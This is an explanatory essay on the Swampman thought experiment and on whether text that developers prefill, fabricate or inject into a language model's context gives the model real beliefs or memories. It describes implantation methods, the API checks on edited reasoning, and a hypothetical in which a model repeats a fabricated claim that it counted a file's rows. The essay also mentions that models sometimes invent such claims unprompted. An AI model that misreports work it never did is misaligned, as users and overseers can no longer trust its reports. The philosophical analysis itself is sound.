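# Swampman and implanted text: do prefilled or edited transcripts give a language model real beliefs?

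## Swampman, mental content and text placed in a model's context

Swampman is an imaginary, exact physical double of a man that comes into existence by accident and has no past. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced it in 1987 and denied that it would have any thoughts. Philosophers still argue over the case because it tests the many theories of the mind that say a mental state's history helps determine what the state is about, or whether it is about anything.

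The Swampman argument has also been applied to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. A model works from a written record of the conversation so far, called its *context*. A developer can add a sentence that the model never produced to its side of the conversation, and the model may continue as if the sentence were its own. If it then answers questions in line with that sentence, does it believe the sentence?

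Current-role functionalists judge the resulting state by its current role, meaning what produces it, what it combines with and what it brings about. They count it as a belief if it functions as one, whoever wrote the words. On a historical theory of content, the state's history also matters, so a sentence with the wrong history may leave the model with a different kind of state, or with none that is about the world.

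### Davidson's accidental double

The Swampman story comes from Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), an essay on how people can know their own thoughts. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree becomes a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica moves just as he did. It leaves the swamp, meets his friends, and seems to know them and greet them in English. It then moves into his house and seems to go on writing philosophy, and nobody can tell that anything has changed.

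Davidson argues that his replica cannot recognize his friends, "since it never cognized anything in the first place". It cannot know their names, though it seems to, and it cannot remember his house. It does not mean what Davidson meant by the sound "house", because it never learned the sound in a setting that could have given it that meaning, or any other. He concludes that he cannot see how the replica means anything by its sounds or has any thoughts. This conclusion rests on his view that what a speaker's words and thoughts are about depends on the speaker's past dealings with those things.

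Davidson limits this claim in a footnote, which leaves open that a thing made by accident or by design could think. Once Swampman has built up a causal history with the things around it, one could sensibly describe it as remembering them or thinking of them. Davidson also says there that the idea is not original and points to a very similar example by the philosopher Stephen Stich. Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content draws on evolutionary biology, had given her own example of an accidental double in 1984. As she recalls in *On Swampkinds*, she denied that it had beliefs because it lacked an evolutionary past.

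### Content and error

The *content* of a mental state is what the state is about, or how it represents things as being. Because of its content, a belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. Memories and perceptions also have content, so they can be accurate or inaccurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often treat the capacity to *misrepresent* as essential to representing anything.

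Error is hard for a causal theory of content to explain. On the simplest such theory, a type of state represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Intuitively, she has made a mistake. But a fox has now caused a state of this type, so on the simple theory the state cannot have meant *cat*. At best it meant *cat or small fox*, in which case Joan is right. The same reasoning would remove any other apparent error by widening the content to include its cause. A workable theory needs some way to distinguish the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state, and the state's history is one place to look for it.

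A theory of content has to explain why a state has any content at all and why it has that content rather than some other. Davidson's essay contains an example of each problem. Shortly after the Swampman story, he describes Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks just like water but is a different substance. A woman on Earth learned the word "water" from water, and her physical twin learned it from the lookalike. Both women have thoughts, but Putnam argues that their words refer to different liquids. Swampman raises the more basic problem, because Davidson denies that the replica's sounds refer to anything. Both cases assume, as many philosophers do, including most who tie content to biological function, that two beings can be physically identical from the skin inwards and still differ in what their states are about.

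### How a model takes in text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, an *autoregressive* model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one, the program adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. For a text of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

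P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Chat models also process a conversation as one sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used software library for running openly published models. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and the software joins them, usually with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins or ends. Only these markers and the wording itself attribute a passage to the model or to somebody else.

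To predict the next token the model draws on its processing of all the earlier ones. At each layer of the network, every token yields a *key* and a *value*, both lists of numbers. The newest token yields a *query*. The model compares the query with each stored key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

outputₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where the weights aₜᵢ come from a softmax over qₜ · kᵢ / √d

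Here *d* is the length of a key, and the sum runs over the tokens up to and including position *t*. Since a token can draw only on earlier ones, later tokens don't change its keys and values. The program can therefore store and reuse them in what is called the *key-value cache*. Hugging Face's *Caching* describes the cache as a way to save computation, but it also serves as the model's working record of the conversation.

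The cache entry for a token depends only on the token, the tokens before it, and the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. It doesn't depend on how the token got into the sequence. Even a word the model has just generated has to go back in as input before it can affect what follows. An implanted transcript therefore leaves the same cache, apart from small rounding differences, as its *self-written duplicate*, a transcript with exactly the same tokens in which the model did produce its own turns. But implanted text usually doesn't match what the model would have written, and experimenters have looked for traces of the mismatch in models' internal activity.

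Commercial services usually require the customer's software to send the entire conversation again with each request. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models works this way by default and keeps nothing between requests (*Using the Messages API*). A model's real earlier words therefore reach it by the same route as invented ones.

### Ways of implanting text

The smallest implantation is a *prefill*, in which a developer writes the first words of a reply and the model continues from there. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the developer supplies "The answer is (" and the model adds "C". In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique for purposes such as fixing a format or keeping a fictional character consistent. Anthropic dropped support with the Claude 4.6 models, according to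 its *Prompting best practices*. As of December 2026, models of the 4.5 generation and earlier accept a prefill while they remain in service, and newer ones return an error.

Prefilling remains available elsewhere. Hugging Face's library has a setting that makes a model continue the last message instead of starting a new one. Huawei Cloud, which hosts models for other companies, documented the same option in August 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes one for the Qwen models as of April 2025. The evidence for OpenAI is limited and old. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a forum thread from the time of GPT-4o, one developer tells another that the chat interface treats assistant messages as history and will not continue them.

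Newer Claude models don't accept prefills, but the philosophical question still arises because a developer can supply a complete fabricated earlier turn. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and its sample code sends such a message to Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", but this presumption can be false because the developer fills in the text.

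*Edited reasoning* is a change to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is simple with open models, because Hugging Face's library lets a developer write the start of the reasoning for the model to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI can return reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can send back later. On its recent models, Anthropic also ties each block of reasoning to the exact instructions, tools and messages that came before it, as *Preserved thinking* explains. If a customer edits any of these and sends the block back, the request fails, or the service drops the block and the model answers without it. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, the check has applied to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since their release on 9 November 2026. On four other recent models, Anthropic applies it only to accounts opened since 31 August. Google's *Thought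 Signatures* describes a related mechanism for Gemini, whose requests to use a tool carry a signature that the developer must return in its original place.

The service runs these checks on the conversation history before any text reaches the model. They do not keep implanted text out, because a developer can still write an assistant turn with no reasoning attached.

Text can also be implanted without anyone making it up. Software often passes a conversation from one model to another, to save money or because the first is unavailable, and the second model's context then includes turns that appear as its own but were written by the first. Anthropic gives instructions for this, including for turns from other companies' models. It also notes that some Claude models cannot read the reasoning of others. When Opus 5.5 takes over a conversation from Fable 5.1, for example, it receives the conclusions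 but none of the reasoning behind them.

In *activation injection*, a researcher with access to a model's internals leaves the text unchanged and adds a pattern of numbers directly to the model's activity at some layer, perhaps one that usually accompanies a certain topic, then observes what the model does next. The model could have written any implanted sentence itself, but an injected pattern need not correspond to any text, so comparing transcripts cannot isolate its effect.

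### The file with 412 rows

In a hypothetical case, a user gives an assistant a data file and asks for help with it. The assistant has a tool for opening files but does not use it. A developer then inserts a finished assistant turn: "I opened the file and counted 412 rows." The file actually has 398. A few messages later, the user asks how many rows there are, and the model answers 412.

The printed answer is false whatever one thinks about machine minds, because English speakers have settled what its words mean. The philosophical question is whether the state of the model that led to the answer is about the file. If that state has no content, the model has produced a false sentence without itself being wrong about anything, much as a photocopier does when it copies a page of errors. If the state has content, it might represent the file as having 412 rows, or it might represent only that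 the conversation contains a report of 412 rows, in which case it is accurate. The simple causal theory doesn't help here, because a developer typed the figure and no file had any part in causing it.

Even if the state is about the file, it may not be a belief, since people can entertain a content without believing it, as when an actor speaks lines, a lawyer argues from a premise for the sake of the case, or a reader follows a novel. One could test whether the model uses 412 when the user asks for an average per row, and whether it gives up the figure after opening the file or when offered a reward for accuracy. For a functionalist, such results would largely settle whether the model believes the figure, but a historical theorist could accept them all and still ask where the state came from.

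Memory also requires that the remembered event happened. The inserted sentence is false about both the file and the model's own past. If the file really did have 412 rows, the model's answer would be correct, and it might even have a true belief about the file, but it still couldn't remember counting the rows because it never counted them.

The same transcript can follow from at least three different pasts. In the first, someone implants the sentence "I opened the file and counted 412 rows", and the model has no count to remember. In the second, the self-written duplicate, the model writes that sentence unprompted without having opened anything, as models sometimes do, so it has no count to remember either. In the third, the model opens the file, miscounts 398 rows as 412 and reports the result, and the software later deletes the record of the file access to save space. The model wrote the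 sentence in both the second and third cases, but it counted rows only in the third. A theory that makes memory depend on the past has to specify which of these facts memory requires.

### Training history and conversation history

Inserting the sentence changes only part of the model's past. A model's *training history* is the process that set its weights, first through training on an enormous body of text and then, in most cases, through further training on conversations. Its *conversation history* is the series of events that put these particular words into this context, including who wrote them. When the developer inserts the sentence about 412 rows, the training history stays the same, so the model acquired its ways of handling "file", "row" and "412" exactly as it would have without the tampering. The conversation history is different, but it is not missing. Unlike the lightning that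 created Swampman, a person chose those words and knew what they meant.

Swampman, by contrast, has no history of any kind. Millikan lists four features of an ordinary human thought, such as a man's thought of his wife. Evolution has shaped the thinker's species. His ideas have developed through contact with the things they concern, or with other people who had such contact. His brain has a certain internal wiring. He also has dispositions that connect him with things outside him, so that his wife's presence tends to cause thoughts of her and his plans about her tend to affect her. Swampman begins with the wiring, and apparently with dispositions like these, but he lacks the evolutionary history and the history of contact.

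In ordinary life the four features occur together, so nobody needs to decide which of them the word "thought" depends on. Millikan compares Swampman to William James's story of campers who circle a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing them. The campers have gone round the squirrel in one sense but not in another, and past usage does not settle which sense is right. She thinks anyone who argues about Swampman should explain why the dispute is about more than a choice of words. Disputes about implanted text need the same explanation, though a different combination of the features is present in that case.

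A closer counterpart to Swampman would be a model with no training history, such as one created when a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. This copy would give the same answers as the original, and Davidson's doubts would fully apply to it. They do not apply directly to a trained model with one false sentence in its context. To judge the 412 rows, a historical theorist must first decide whether the history that fixes content is the training, the conversation, or both.

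## The functionalist case that an implanted state is a belief

Current-role functionalists think neither training history nor conversation history makes a state a belief, so they don't have to choose between the two. They disagree about what a state's present role includes, particularly whether it includes the state's usual causes and things outside the thinker.

### States in a machine table

Functionalism began with a comparison between minds and simple computing machines. The American philosopher Ned Block, in *What is functionalism*, describes a machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states:

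| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 | "Odd" | S₂ |
| S₂ | 1 | "Even" | S₁ |

Block holds that the nature of S₁ consists entirely in its relations to inputs, outputs and the other state. To be in S₁ is to be in the first of two states, where an input of 1 makes the machine output "Odd" and switch to the second state, and another 1 makes it output "Even" and switch back. The machine could be made of gears or transistors.

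The table doesn't specify how the machine got into its state. Suppose an engineer sets a new machine to S₂ by hand. It is now in the same state as an older machine that started in S₁ and has received one 1, so the next 1 will make both print "Even". This will be correct for the older machine, which will have received two 1s, but wrong for the new one, which will have received only one.

Hilary Putnam proposed in *The nature of mental states* (1975) that pain is a state of this general kind. His machines are *probabilistic automata*, whose tables give the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of a state and a set of sensory inputs. A creature's *Total State* is the state it is in at a given time, relative to such a table. Someone who knows this state knows a good deal about how the creature is likely to behave, but may know nothing about its chemistry.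 Putnam saw this as an advantage over the theory that mental states are physical-chemical states of the brain. He thought it very likely that mammals and octopuses share at least one psychological state, such as hunger, that has a different physical basis in each.

Putnam points out that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so being one is not enough for a creature to feel pain. It must also have the right sort of organization, which he suggests includes something like a set of preferences and something like an inductive logic that lets it learn from experience. A functionalist who follows him would ask for similar things before crediting a language model with beliefs.

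### Causal roles

As Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, the simplest version of functionalism identifies each mental state with a machine's total state, which covers everything about the machine at once. That fits badly with belief, because a person has many beliefs at the same time and can lose one while keeping the others. On the simple version, two people could share the belief that Paris is in France only if all their other mental states matched too.

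According to the American philosopher David Lewis in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), people share a large and mostly unspoken body of knowledge about how minds work, known as folk psychology. It associates each kind of mental state with a *typical causal role*, meaning the stimuli and other states that typically cause it, and the behaviour and other states that it typically helps to cause. The word "pain" refers to whatever state occupies the pain role, which in humans is presumably some pattern of neural activity. A state that fits the role imperfectly may still deserve the name.

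For belief, the role also has to settle the content. Lewis starts with a person's whole system of beliefs and desires. Perception changes this system, and the system tends to cause behaviour that would serve the person's desires if the beliefs were true. Its content is whatever assignment of beliefs and desires makes best sense of the behaviour it tends to cause. Lewis leaves open whether the system consists of separate sentences. It may be more like a map, in which no piece shows only that one suburb is east of another.

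A language model can disagree with the user's messages, so it doesn't believe every sentence in its context. On Lewis's approach, whether even a sentence in the assistant's turn is a belief depends on what the model goes on to do with it.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines the *conceptual role* of a mental symbol as the part of its causal role that concerns reasoning and decision. He compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects of herring that bear on human dining. To illustrate conceptual role, he describes an arrow in a thinker's internal code that joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if, for example, adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".

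The same standard applies to the inserted sentence about 412 rows. Suppose the user says the entries in one column add up to 8,240 and asks for the average. A model that takes the file to have 412 rows will answer 20. The file actually has 398 rows, so the correct answer is about 20.7.

### Why Swampman would have beliefs

The strongest argument that Swampman has beliefs is that they would explain what he does. If Davidson's house catches fire while Swampman is in it, he runs outside. The ordinary explanation is that he believes the house is on fire and wants to live. Anyone who rejects this explanation must replace the belief with another state that is caused by the same smoke, combines with the same substitute for a desire, and makes him run. A psychologist could apply the same laws to Davidson and his replica without losing any predictive accuracy.

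Block argues in a similar way about Twin Earth, the planet with a liquid that looks like water but isn't. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and he jumps into a swimming pool, while his twin, whose trousers are also on fire, jumps into a pool of the other liquid. Block agrees that their thoughts are about different liquids, but thinks they must also have something in common that explains why both men jump.

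He adds an argument about a tour bus with half its passengers from Earth and half from Twin Earth. The two groups do not differ in any relevant way in their genes or past bodily stimulation. If psychologists classified the passengers' attitudes only by which liquid they concerned, they would have to attribute much of the variation among the passengers to a factor that has never affected a protein or a synapse. Block compares this to action at a distance. The argument does not apply directly to Swampman, because he and Davidson differ in past stimulation. But Swampman's body has, by accident, every effect that Davidson's past left on Davidson's body, so the missing past makes no difference to how he will respond.

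Lewis reaches the same conclusion by arguing against the theory that all content is *wide*, meaning that it depends on the particular outside things a thinker has had some connection with. The theory implies that a brain in a bottle, living in a computer's virtual reality, shares no beliefs with an ordinary person whose brain is in exactly the same states, and that a newly formed Swampman believes nothing. Lewis finds both results absurd. He thinks there must be some good sense in which these duplicates believe what their originals do, and therefore a *narrow* content that does not depend on outside connections.

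His example is the belief that the stuff one has heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. This belief is partly about the believer, and it is true if what the believer has heard of under that name falls from clouds. A newly formed Swampman has never heard of anything, so on this account his belief would be false. It would still have content, since only something with content can be false.

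Many people also find it obvious that Swampman thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, most people who considered the question would probably hold that content depends only on what a thinker is like internally. This intuition is not very strong evidence, since many philosophers have given it up in response to arguments such as Putnam's. Whether people credit Swampman with thoughts also seems to depend partly on how well he fits his surroundings. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, notes that even people who credit him with thoughts on Earth would credit him with few or none on a planet where nothing resembled the kinds of things found here and the light was too chaotic to see by.

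A more serious objection is that what Swampman shares with Davidson may not be content. Block reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor once accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction" for removing content's relation to the world and assuming that the remainder must still be semantic. Block agrees that such fallacies exist, since taking the colour away from redness does not leave colourless redness. But he thinks this dispute is about words, and says readers who dislike the phrase "narrow content" can speak of a determinant of content instead.

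That offer weakens the case that Swampman has beliefs, because a mere determinant of content could be present without any belief. Lewis instead holds that narrow content is content in the full sense, with truth conditions, so his version better supports the claim that Swampman has beliefs.

Even Lewis's version guarantees that duplicates share narrow content only if they also belong to the same kind and live under the same laws of nature, because it defines a mental state by its typical role in creatures of a certain kind. An accidental replica may not belong to the human kind. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, suggests that people treat Swampman as one of them "by courtesy" because he resembles them. In Stalnaker's view, the beliefs they then attribute to Swampman have ordinary wide content, and if he is thirsty, he wants water.

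### Identical tokens and identical states

A single model in two conversations needs no such allowance, because the same trained weights process the implanted transcript and its self-written duplicate. The model therefore belongs to the same kind in both conversations, whatever that kind is.

A trained model also fits Putnam's definition of a probabilistic automaton. Its inputs are the tokens that arrive from outside and its outputs are the tokens that it generates. Nobody could print the table, but the weights determine every entry. If *w* stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far, then

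stateₜ = F(w, x₁, …, xₜ)

P(next token | x₁, …, xₜ) = G(w, stateₜ)

Now let *A* be a complete record of who wrote each token. Adding it changes nothing:

P(next token | x₁, …, xₜ, A) = P(next token | x₁, …, xₜ)

The markers that assign a turn to the assistant are also tokens, and they are the same in both transcripts. As with the hand-set counting machine, nothing in the state shows how it was reached.

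Whatever the user writes later, the model will give every possible reply the same probability in both conversations. It will be as likely in one as in the other to divide by 412, defend the figure, or drop it after opening the file. Any trace that unlikely words leave in the model's internal activity will also be the same, because the self-written duplicate contains the same words.

So if the state after the self-written sentence is a belief because of its present role, the state after the implanted sentence is a belief too. Someone could still hold that neither is a belief because language models lack the right organization. A historical theorist can accept that the two states are internally identical but deny that one must be a belief if the other is, just as Davidson denied that his replica had thoughts.

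The argument would be less interesting if self-written duplicates were impossible. In fact every implanted turn has a possible duplicate, as long as the sampling step can choose any token. The model gives each candidate token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. The sentence "I opened the file and counted 412 rows." comes to about ten tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.05 when its turn comes, the chance of the whole sentence is

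0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 10¹³

A service that sampled a million replies to the same prompt every second would produce the sentence about once every four months on average. If the developer had chosen words to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 per token, the model would write them in about 35 percent of runs. A thousand tokens at 0.05 each would have a chance of about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹, so in practice the model would never write them. The functionalist does not need this to happen, just as Davidson did not need a real lightning strike, because the possible duplicate only gives another description of the state the model is already in.

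### Exceptions to the identity

Many services restrict which tokens the sampling step can choose. One common method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If any token of the implanted sentence falls outside the set, the model could not have written the sentence under those settings. But tokens are discarded only after the model has computed their probabilities, so the restriction limits which states the model can reach unaided without changing the state that a given transcript puts it in. A functionalist who counts the sampling step as part of the thinker can accept this limit, since people also come to believe things they would never have thought of on their own.

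A more complicated exception arises when the software removes a model's reasoning from the conversation after the model has answered. While the model is writing "412", its state depends on reasoning that the implanted case lacks. If the software then recomputes the cache from the remaining text, the two conversations match again.

A service could instead delete the reasoning and keep the old cache entries for the answer. The model computed those entries with the reasoning in its context, so its state would still depend on tokens that no longer appear in the transcript, though not on who wrote them. To produce the same state, a developer would have to implant the reasoning too and delete it in the same way. If the reasoning stays in the context, a turn the model wrote contains tokens that an answer implanted without reasoning lacks, so the two aren't duplicates and the argument doesn't apply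 to them.

Rounding also causes small differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. The hardware processes many tokens at once when a model reads a long passage, but one at a time when the model generates text, so the order of the additions may differ. The cache for a sentence can therefore differ in its last digits depending on whether the model generated the sentence or read it. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model outputs.

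These differences don't reliably show who wrote a text, because they can also arise between two readings of the same text, for instance when the service processes it alongside different numbers of other requests. And when a service rereads the whole conversation with each request, the model's own turns no longer differ from invented ones in this respect. Strictly speaking, then, the two states are identical except for rounding. Functionalists can accept that exception because they define mental states by roles that are much coarser than rounding differences.

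Activation injection is different in kind because it adds the injected pattern *v* as an input, so the state becomes F(w, x₁, …, xₜ, v). There may then be no matching state produced by the model's own writing, and the functionalist has to judge the injected state by its own role.

Nothing in Lewis's theory stops an artificially produced state from being a belief. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis sets out an opponent's argument that nobody can know what Vegemite tastes like without tasting it or receiving "counterfeit traces" of the experience by artificial means. He replies that knowing what a taste is like is a set of abilities, such as recognizing it, imagining it and predicting whether one would want a second helping. Artificial traces could presumably supply those abilities as well as tasting would. By the same reasoning, an injected pattern could give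 a model the belief that the file has 412 rows as well as a sentence could if it gave the model all the dispositions that go with that belief, but not if it only made the model more likely to print "412".

### States with the wrong cause

The argument from identical tokens concerns a state's effects, but many functionalists, including Lewis, also define a state's role by its typical causes. Counting the rows of a file typically causes the belief that one has counted them, and in the example nobody counted them. A functionalist might therefore deny that the implanted state is a belief that the model has counted the rows.

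Functionalism would be mistaken if it required every instance of a belief to have its typical cause. Nobody could then wrongly believe they had counted something, because that belief could only come from actual counting. But people are often sure they have locked a door when they haven't. A workable theory has to define a belief's role by what usually causes it and allow exceptions.

Lewis worked out how to do this in his 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". The paper describes a madman whose pain comes from exercise on an empty stomach and turns his thoughts to mathematics. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that, on Lewis's account, a state is pain for a population if it has the causes and effects of pain in its members, "with few exceptions". An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is a human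 in the state that plays the role of pain in other humans, so he is in pain.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the idea to belief. A man might believe himself a fool even though nothing in his behaviour supports that interpretation, because he is in a state that, in people generally, amounts to this belief. Lewis compares him to a defective pocket calculator. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. A faulty unit in that state also has that number in the register, even if the fault prevents the state from having its usual effects.

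The implanted row count is a much milder case than the madman or the calculator. Its effects may all be normal, and only its cause is unusual. If this state generally arises after the model has counted a file's rows, Lewis can treat the implanted instance as a permitted exception.

Lewis limits this by saying that exceptions cannot be too common. Suppose a company used a model only with fabricated histories, so that a developer had written almost every "I counted" in its context. Counting would then not be the typical cause of the resulting state, and Lewis's rule would give no reason to regard the state as a belief that the model had counted. Who wrote the words could therefore matter, but only as a pattern over many conversations. The pattern need not come from past conversations, because Lewis counts some of the ways that members of a population might have been, along with the ways they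 are. His view therefore differs from theories on which a state needs a history to have a function.

It is unclear which population is right for a language model. It might be all runs of the same model, all language models, or the people whose writing the model learned from. Lewis gives four considerations: the population should be human, it should include the individual, the individual should be unexceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind. Alward argues that no ranking of these gives the right answer in every case, and one of his examples is an intelligent robot. Robots of similar design are not a natural kind. To judge the robot by other robots rather than by humans, we have to give being unexceptional more weight than being human. But to judge the madman by other humans, rather than by some wider group of animals in which his odd state would be normal, we have to do the reverse.

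A language model raises the same difficulty as the robot, and this difficulty leaves open whether a model has beliefs at all. But it does not distinguish an implanted sentence from one the model wrote itself, because the right population for the model is the same in both conversations.

### Short and long roles

Functionalists also disagree about where a role ends. Block says his conceptual roles "stop at the skin", beginning with stimulation of the body and ending with its movements. He contrasts them with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's, which include a thinker's dealings with the objects he sees and handles. For a language model, the equivalent of the skin is the point where tokens go in and come out.

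An implanted transcript and its self-written duplicate have the same short role because their tokens are the same. But a short role can't make the model's state about one particular file, since the state would have the same short role if the user had attached a different file with the same name, or had only pretended to attach one. Block accepts this and adds a second component to meaning, which connects a representation with things in the world. He leaves open how the connection works.

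A long role includes the file itself, which can be understood in two ways. On one reading, the role consists entirely of present connections, such as which file the model would open if the user asked it to check the figure. Swampman has such connections from his first moment in Davidson's house, where he would reach for the real door handle. On this reading, the implanted transcript and its duplicate also have the same long role, provided the same file is attached to both conversations.

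The other reading includes the path by which the file led to this particular figure. It distinguishes the three possible pasts behind the sentence about 412 rows, but not by author. The file played a part in producing the figure if the model opened it and miscounted, but not if the developer made the figure up or the model did so unprompted. A functionalist who cares about such paths has no reason to treat a model's own inventions any better than a developer's.

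For Lewis, by contrast, a person believes something about an object if he takes himself to stand in a certain relation to a thing with some property, and he does stand in that relation to the object. In the example, the model takes itself to have received a file with 412 rows, and the user did give it a file. The belief is therefore about that file. The connection to the file comes from the user's genuine message, since the developer's sentence supplied only the number. Lewis's theory thus depends on some history, because the user gave the model the file in the past, but it does not depend on who wrote the assistant's turn.

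The implanted sentence is harder to compare with a genuine count, because after a genuine count the context usually also includes the request to open the file and the contents that came back. Even the short roles are therefore only similar. Block admits he has no rule for deciding when two roles are the same. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by "tiger". He would replace the choice between same and different with degrees of similarity. This suggests that the model's state could be more or less like the belief that follows a real count, with no sharp point at which it becomes that belief.

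Stalnaker sees a related problem in one of Lewis's proposals, which uses a thinker's whole theory of the world to help interpret every sentence in it. Any change to the theory would then change the meaning of nearly everything the thinker says. A model with the sentence about 412 rows in its context would mean something slightly different by "file" than the same model without it, so it would be hard to say that the two disagreed about the file's length. The comparison with a self-written duplicate avoids both problems because the two contexts are identical.

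### The functionalist verdict on the 412 rows

Suppose the model consistently treats the file as having 412 rows, using the figure in its calculations and giving it up after opening the file. If the model is the sort of system that can have beliefs, functionalists should say that it believed the file had 412 rows. The belief was about the file the user attached, and it was false. They should say the same if the model had written the sentence itself without opening anything.

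Suppose instead that the model repeats the figure when the user asks what it said earlier, but opens the file when it needs the number for a calculation. Its state then accurately represents what the transcript contains. Functionalists should deny that the model believes the file has 412 rows, again regardless of who typed the sentence. Only experiments can show which of these descriptions fits a real model.

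The model may also rely on what the sentence reports about the model's past, for instance by telling the user that there is no need to check. Functionalists can then say that the model has a second false belief, that it counted. They need not say that it remembers counting, because remembering requires that the counting happened, and a state's present role cannot make that true.

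## Davidson's case that thought and memory need a personal past

A person can remember counting rows only if they actually counted them. Davidson thinks that having thoughts also depends on the past, though less directly. He compares thoughts to sunburn to explain how they can depend on the past and still be states of a person's body.

### Sunburn

Suppose two people have skin burns that no examination could tell apart. The sun caused one burn and something else caused the other, so only the first is a sunburn. A sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it.

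Davidson uses the comparison against Putnam, who took the Twin Earth story to show that meanings are not in the head. Davidson thinks a belief about water can be in the head even though it is about water only because of the believer's past. Two people can therefore be physically alike and have different thoughts, just as one can be a grandfather when the other isn't.

Davidson also considers a made-up word, "sunnishburn", for a burn of this type whatever its cause. A doctor can recognize sunnishburn just by looking at the skin. Functionalists in effect treat "belief" like "sunnishburn", while Davidson treats it like "sunburn". The comparison shows that his position is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that "belief" works like "sunburn".

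The reason comes from Davidson's account of how words and thoughts become connected with things. If only sightings of the moon cause someone to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon" and probably expresses the thought that the moon is there. Davidson argues that without such a connection between meanings and causes, nobody could discover what other people mean or think. He allows that people can make mistakes, and that they can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. But he insists that all thought and language must have a foundation in direct historical connections with things, which Swampman lacks.

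These connections form during the individual's own life. Davidson says that Swampman only needs time to acquire a suitable history, but time could not give him the evolutionary past that Millikan thinks he lacks. A normal evolutionary past would not be enough for Davidson either, since two women with the same ancestors would mean different liquids by "water" if one had grown up on Earth and the other on Twin Earth.

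Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, uses Roderick Chisholm's idea of a *rooted property* to describe what Swampman lacks. In the relevant sense, a thing can have a rooted property at one time only if it also exists at some other time. Examples include being divorced and taking a second holiday in the same place. Leclerc adds remembering one's father, recognizing a friend and knowing what a word means.

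Some of Leclerc's examples are more secure than others. Both sides can agree that Swampman doesn't recognize Davidson's friends, because recognizing people implies having met them before. But knowing the meaning of a word is a rooted property only if it requires having learned the word, and a functionalist would deny that it does. Similarly, a model can have counted the rows only if it did something earlier, but the two sides disagree about whether it must also have done something earlier to believe that there are 412 rows.

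### Objections to the argument

Leclerc thinks sunburn is a poor comparison because a belief about water represents water, while a burn doesn't represent the sun that caused it. This is a fair criticism. Davidson has to show that a state's causes can make it about something, and only his argument about the moon attempts that.

Leclerc also doubts that Swampman could talk as fluently as the story requires. To use a word creatively, a speaker has to judge that a new situation resembles earlier ones in which the word applied, and Swampman has never been in an earlier situation. But Davidson's earlier situations helped shape his brain, and Swampman's brain is in the same state, which should be enough to make him say the same things. If Leclerc is right that these judgements require a past, Swampman talks fluently without making them, which is close to what Davidson believed.

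In *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Read and Allesøe argue that the thought experiment undermines itself. When the lightning strikes, Davidson's brain contains information about his posture and location. Swampman's brain contains the same information, but he is in a different part of the swamp, so it conflicts with what he sees and feels. They add that a being who comes into existence in an instant at first lacks the short stretch of time that people experience as "now". They expect Swampman to be deeply confused and perhaps insane, so everyone could tell him from Davidson. The problem would go away if he appeared exactly where Davidson had been and had Davidson's past, but then "Swampman" would just be a new name for Davidson.

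The point about place is easy to answer, because Swampman could appear in another swamp that looked and felt exactly like the first and still lack Davidson's past. The point about time is harder, because Read and Allesøe say that a snapshot of a body at one instant leaves out some physical facts about it, such as its motion. But this doesn't affect the comparison between an implanted transcript and its self-written duplicate. A language model computes in separate steps, so a snapshot of its state at one step leaves nothing out.

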